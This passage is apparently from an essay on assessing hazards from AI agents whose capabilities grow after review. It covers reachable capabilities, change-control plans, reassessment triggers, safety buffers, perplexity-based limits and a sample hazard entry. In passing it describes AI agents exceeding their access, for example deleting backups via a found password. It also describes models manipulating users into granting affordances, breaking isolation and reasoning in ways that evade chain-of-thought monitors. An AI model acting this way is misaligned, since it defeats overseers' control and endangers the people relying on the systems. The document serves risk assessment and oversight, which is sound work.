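There is good evidence that training after pretraining can add a great deal to a model's capabilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, compares models by their pretraining loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting text before its developer trains it to do anything else. According to his figures, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 and o3 has 0.902, but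 they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many tests. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them, with a loss of 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3. Most of the difference must come from what happened after pretraining. Some of it is probably extra computing, since o1 and o3 reason at length before they answer.

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI separately measured the effect of giving models more computing power. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, improved performance on simulated network attacks by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the models needed no extra skill to get this improvement.

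Copies help even if they never communicate. If one agent gets into a server in 2% of attempts, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent agents gets in is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

Agents that share what they learn can perform even better, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. An assessor who tested a single copy would have had little warning of either effect. There is less evidence about memory, and it consists mostly of individual incidents.

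### What a system has and what it could reach

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey et al., 2023) gives auditors a way to describe some of this growth before it happens. A system's contextual capabilities are what it can do with the affordances it has now. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using those affordances to gain others.

Suppose the coding agent's credentials cover a dozen servers, and an old configuration file on one of them contains the password for the backup store. Nobody gave the agent access to the backups, and a test of what it can do with its own credentials wouldn't cover them. But the agent can read the file, so deleting the backups is a reachable capability. It could also ask the engineer for administrator rights and get them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which uses Sharkey and colleagues' definition of affordances,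 advises companies to consider that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting additional affordances.

The distinction helps the assessor focus on the route. The company can delete the password from the file much more easily than it can make the model less skilled.

A list of the capabilities a system can reach doesn't describe the hazard independently of safeguards. The coding agent is kept off the internet only as long as isolation holds, and it failed to hold in OpenAI's July test. An assessor who leaves the internet off the list is assuming that isolation works, so the list needs a stated baseline, as any other rating does.

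### Rating what is reachable before the next review

One way to revise the definition is to rate the agent for everything it could reach before its next review. Pressure vessel inspectors do something similar. They measure the thickness of a vessel's wall and how fast corrosion is thinning it, then calculate when the wall will be too thin. A widely used American inspection code requires them to look inside again before half of that time has passed.

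This makes sense because the company's decision to run the agent also lasts until the next review. If the assessor allowed for a network scanner in January, the rating remains valid when an engineer gives the agent one in March, even if nobody notices or reports it. The entry also covers the gains that are hardest to notice, such as those from a better prompt.

Unlike corrosion, new AI skills often don't develop at a rate inspectors can measure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year. After an upgrade to one model, answers to long-standing questions started arriving one after another. The earlier models' results would have given an assessor little reason to forecast this. Assessors can guard against surprises by assuming the worst, but then nearly every agent gets the top rating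 and the ratings don't help anyone choose between agents.

A company controls much of what its agent can reach. It can fix the model version, limit the computing power for each job and refuse to add tools. If it does, the assessor can base the rating on those limits instead of guessing.

### Approving a range of change in advance

Medical device makers already have a procedure for systems that change after approval. Since December 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve future changes to a device along with the device itself. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. For example, a company whose software looks for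 signs of stroke on brain scans might get permission to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as it still catches a set share of strokes in a fixed test.

The EU has a comparable rule for high-risk AI systems that keep learning after sale. Changes that the provider specified in its original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment.

For the coding agent, the company would write down a set of permitted models $M$ and a set of permitted deployments $D$, and rate the worst combination:

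$$R_{\text{range}} = \max_{m \in M,\; d \in D} R(m, d, S \setminus L)$$

The assessed range might allow any model that scores below a set level on an intrusion test, up to ten copies, and up to eight hours of work per job. An engineer can update the agent without reopening the assessment as long as the agent stays within that range. The company also has to consider growth before it happens, while it can still decide against some of it.

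But someone has to find that maximum. Three settings for each of the six sources of growth make $3^6 = 729$ combinations, and the worst may be one that nobody tested, such as ten copies sharing notes with a scanner. The FDA's plans avoid most of this problem because they cover narrow devices and changes that the manufacturer makes deliberately. When a user finds a better prompt, the company hasn't planned the change and may never hear about it. The range is also a kind of operational design domain with room for growth, so it depends on controls that keep the agent inside it.

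### Reopening the assessment on a trigger

The third approach keeps the original rating until a trigger prompts a review, and Google uses two kinds of trigger. It sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level, low enough to warn that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. It also checks new versions for material changes after each round of post-training, using their size, origin and benchmark results, and sometimes a lighter version of its dangerous-capability tests. Google repeats the full assessment before an external release if two conditions hold: the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the improvement could materially undermine the reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable.

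The EU's rules for high-risk systems use "substantial modification" as a legal trigger, meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice also carry out lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by time, the computing used to run the model, or the model's affordances.

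Triggers reserve effort for the cases that need it, and they rely more on observation than on forecasts. Google's material-change tests can be easy enough to run on every version, while no company could run a full assessment that often.

However, each trigger responds only to the kind of change it measures. Training compute is a poor guide to later gains. Most fine-tuning takes far less than a third of the original compute, so someone who trained away a model's refusals in an afternoon would stay well under the EU's threshold. A model's total compute can also be a poor guide. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, the threshold in California's SB 53.

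Tools are also an awkward basis for deciding when to reassess an agent. A company might reopen its assessment whenever it adds a connection, but a single connection to the code-hosting service GitHub can let an agent both read proposed changes and commit code. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* therefore argues that capabilities are a more complete unit of analysis than individual tools. It may also be unclear whether the system has changed. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of AI safety research priorities, notes that an external filter can be treated as part of the system or as a control placed around it. If the company defines the system without the filter, switching the filter off does not count as a change to the system.

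Google's second condition also leaves a lot to judgement. An assessor who believes that the monitor works equally well on every model will see no reason to reopen the case for a stronger model, even though the monitor's miss rate may rise with the model's skill. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google may update the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the Critical level. This is reasonable if the first threshold was too cautious, but NASA's engineers came to accept burned O-rings in the same way, so Google should keep the original threshold on record next to the new one.

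### How large the safety buffer should be

The distance between an alert threshold and the dangerous level is a safety buffer. If capability grows at a steady rate, an assessor can calculate how large it needs to be. A common measure is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. Suppose this length doubles every $T$ months, the company reviews the agent every $g$ months, and it needs $b$ months to build better safeguards. In the worst case the agent is just under the threshold at one review, so the company doesn't respond until the next. By the time the safeguards are ready, the task length has grown by a factor of

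$$2^{(g + b)/T}$$

If the length of tasks an agent can complete doubles every four months, which is close to several estimates from 2026, it grows by a factor of $2^{6/4} \approx 2.8$ in the six months between reviews. Allowing two more months to build safeguards raises the factor to $2^{8/4} = 4$. If the company thinks its present safeguards would be inadequate against an agent that can do 40-hour intrusion tasks, it has to set the alert at a quarter of that length, or 10 hours.

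The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR, which publishes the best-known series of these measurements, estimated about seven months for models from 2019 to 2025 and about three months for models since 2024.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.0 times | 6.3 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 4.0 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 2.2 times |

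A company that can't build safeguards faster can reduce the buffer it needs by reviewing more often. Reviews every two months would cut the buffer in the four-month row from 4 times to 2. Measurement errors require a larger buffer. If the test might understate the agent's task length by a factor of 1.5, the company needs a buffer of 6 times instead of 4. *The Singapore Consensus* lists better measurement as a way to reduce the need for large safety margins.

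Doubts about the measure itself are harder to allow for. In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because those tasks are nearly too easy for the best models. An assessor using a fourfold buffer can therefore set a reliable alert only for danger levels up to 64 hours, since the alert for a higher level would be above 16 hours. METR's tasks are also mostly software work that a program can score, which differs from breaking into a defended network. A 50% success rate is an odd standard for attacks, because an agent that succeeds one time in ten may already be dangerous. Finally, the formula assumes smooth growth, which the sudden run of mathematics results gives reason to doubt.

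The buffer is worth calculating even if the doubling time is wrong, because the company has to write down how long it takes to build a safeguard, which many companies have probably never measured.

### Setting limits by what people can oversee

A fourth approach compares the system's capability with people's ability to oversee it. On this view, the coding agent becomes more hazardous if the model improves but the monitoring doesn't, or if the company halves its oversight staff without changing the model.

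On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist proposes common limits that developers commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches some concrete milestone. One example is a successor to monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He would base the limits on perplexity "and other measurements". Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next token. Its logarithm is the same quantity as the loss in Kaplan's comparison:

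$$\ln(\text{perplexity}) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. OpenAI's test text comes from its own internal code, which it held out for the purpose, The Vanguard USA (2026) reports. The last column below converts the figures into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

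| Log-perplexity | Model | What OpenAI saw or expects | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful reasoning in a chain of thought | 40% |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Transformative skills in cybersecurity and mathematics | Above 45% |
| About 0.76 | One recent model | Answers to open mathematics problems | 47% |
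| 0.68 to 0.7 | Future models | Further transformative skills, not yet known | About 50% |

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, supported the measure and added a principle. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if developers align it perfectly, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

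Unlike the other three, this approach can cover skills that no one has identified yet. Pachocki admits that OpenAI doesn't know which skills will appear between 0.68 and 0.7 and may not be testing for them. An assessor can't set an alert threshold for an unknown skill, but could still require better monitoring before anyone trains a model that predicts text that well.

Some evidence also connects perplexity directly with oversight. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity are better at reasoning without writing the reasoning down, which leaves a monitor with less to read. But it also reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. A limit based on pretraining alone would not account for this. OpenAI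 describes both measures as imperfect proxies for monitorability.

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of perplexity, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* sets out:

- Developers use different test text and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress outside pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity.
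- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models get near it, smaller improvements in the score will go with larger gains in intelligence.

The last weakness is serious for anyone setting a buffer, because the measure becomes least sensitive just where the assessor most needs it.

Critics have focused on the first and third. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 117. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, the first scores 0.90 per token, while the second scores 0.65 and appears to have passed the 0.68 mark. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this, though developers would still need a shared text that none of them had trained on. PYMNTS's *OpenAI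 Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a similar complaint about comparability from Microsoft's AI chief.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) takes up the third weakness in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He welcomes the figures but notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity would have registered hardly any of the progress between them. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it.

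Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. His strongest evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's models, in which a limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. According to IT之家, he also expects that developers would rely more on reinforcement learning if a rule restricted only pretraining, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue its score at the expense of everything else. He would instead combine measures including benchmarks run after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a delay before a developer uses a new model to build its successor.

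Pachocki's proposal already allows for other measurements, so it is closer to Kaplan's than the headlines suggest. Kaplan's direct tests seem better as the main measure for defining a hazard, because they concern the relation between the model and its overseers that the limit is meant to protect. Perplexity could still give early warning of skills nobody has thought to test.

The practical gaps are larger. Pachocki's proposal didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to Reuters, as cited in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026). The later post by Altman and Brockman doesn't specify where the first limit falls or name anyone to check compliance, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Until someone specifies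 these details, a developer could declare that its oversight had improved and raise its own limit.

### Unknown triggering conditions in cars

Car engineers have had to handle hazards they can't list in advance. ISO 21448 (2022), a standard for road vehicles, covers functions that cause danger even though nothing has broken. In low sun, for example, an automatic brake might mistake the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle and stop the car on a motorway. The low sun and the bridge are a triggering condition, a feature of the situation that sets off the dangerous behaviour.

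Engineers using the standard sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They redesign the function to handle the known hazardous ones. They search for unknown hazardous ones with simulations and test drives, and set a target for how rare these must be before the car goes on sale. Showing that a car meets a target of one false stop in a million hours takes about three million hours of driving without one, by the same arithmetic as for aircraft. Engineers keep watching for new triggering conditions once customers are driving the car.

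Two parts of this approach would suit AI. First, the engineers include unknown hazards as a separate item in the assessment, with a budget for investigating them, and don't assume that a complete list of known hazards covers every hazard. Second, they expect the list to grow after release.

The statistics don't transfer as well. The three million hours count as evidence because the brake stays the same while the engineers test it. If they change its software, they have to argue that the old hours still apply. The coding agent may change every few weeks, and new capabilities can make a harmless situation hazardous. The password in the old configuration file became a danger when the company gave the agent enough computing power to read everything instead of only the files it was working on. Unlike a road, the agent may also look for ways around an obstacle.

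### A hazard entry with an expiry condition

The company can combine parts of all four approaches in a single entry. In the invented example below, the agent can currently do intrusion tasks that take a skilled person three hours, and the company rates it for tasks of twelve hours, four times that length. The company reopens the entry early if the agent reaches eight hours. If task length doubles every four months, the agent would then pass twelve hours in a little over two months, which is about as long as the company needs to build new safeguards.

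| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent could take over or wipe the servers, or copy customers' records. |
| Who could be harmed | The company, and customers whose records are on the servers. |
| Capability range | Intrusion tasks of up to 12 hours, tested with refusals bypassed. One model version, at most ten copies, at most eight hours of computing for each job, listed tools only. The agent's notes are wiped every week. |
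| Rating without safeguards | High. No credit for isolation, monitoring, review or backups. |
| Safeguards credited | Isolation, monitor and review. In 100 planted attempts by this model version, the monitor and the reviewer both missed 6. |
| Residual risk | About 0.6% a year for the agent as tested. No estimate for the top of the range. |
| Overseer | The colleague on call, who can suspend credentials and end open sessions. In the last unannounced drill he took nine minutes. A named deputy covers his absences. |
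| Search for unknown hazards | Two outside testers spend two days each quarter looking for routes that aren't on this list. |
| Expires | After six months, or at once if anyone changes the model or exceeds a limit in the range; if tests show the agent completing eight-hour intrusion tasks; if the monitor and reviewer together miss more than 6 in 100; or if nobody is on call. |
| On expiry | The agent's credentials lapse until the infrastructure manager signs a new entry. |
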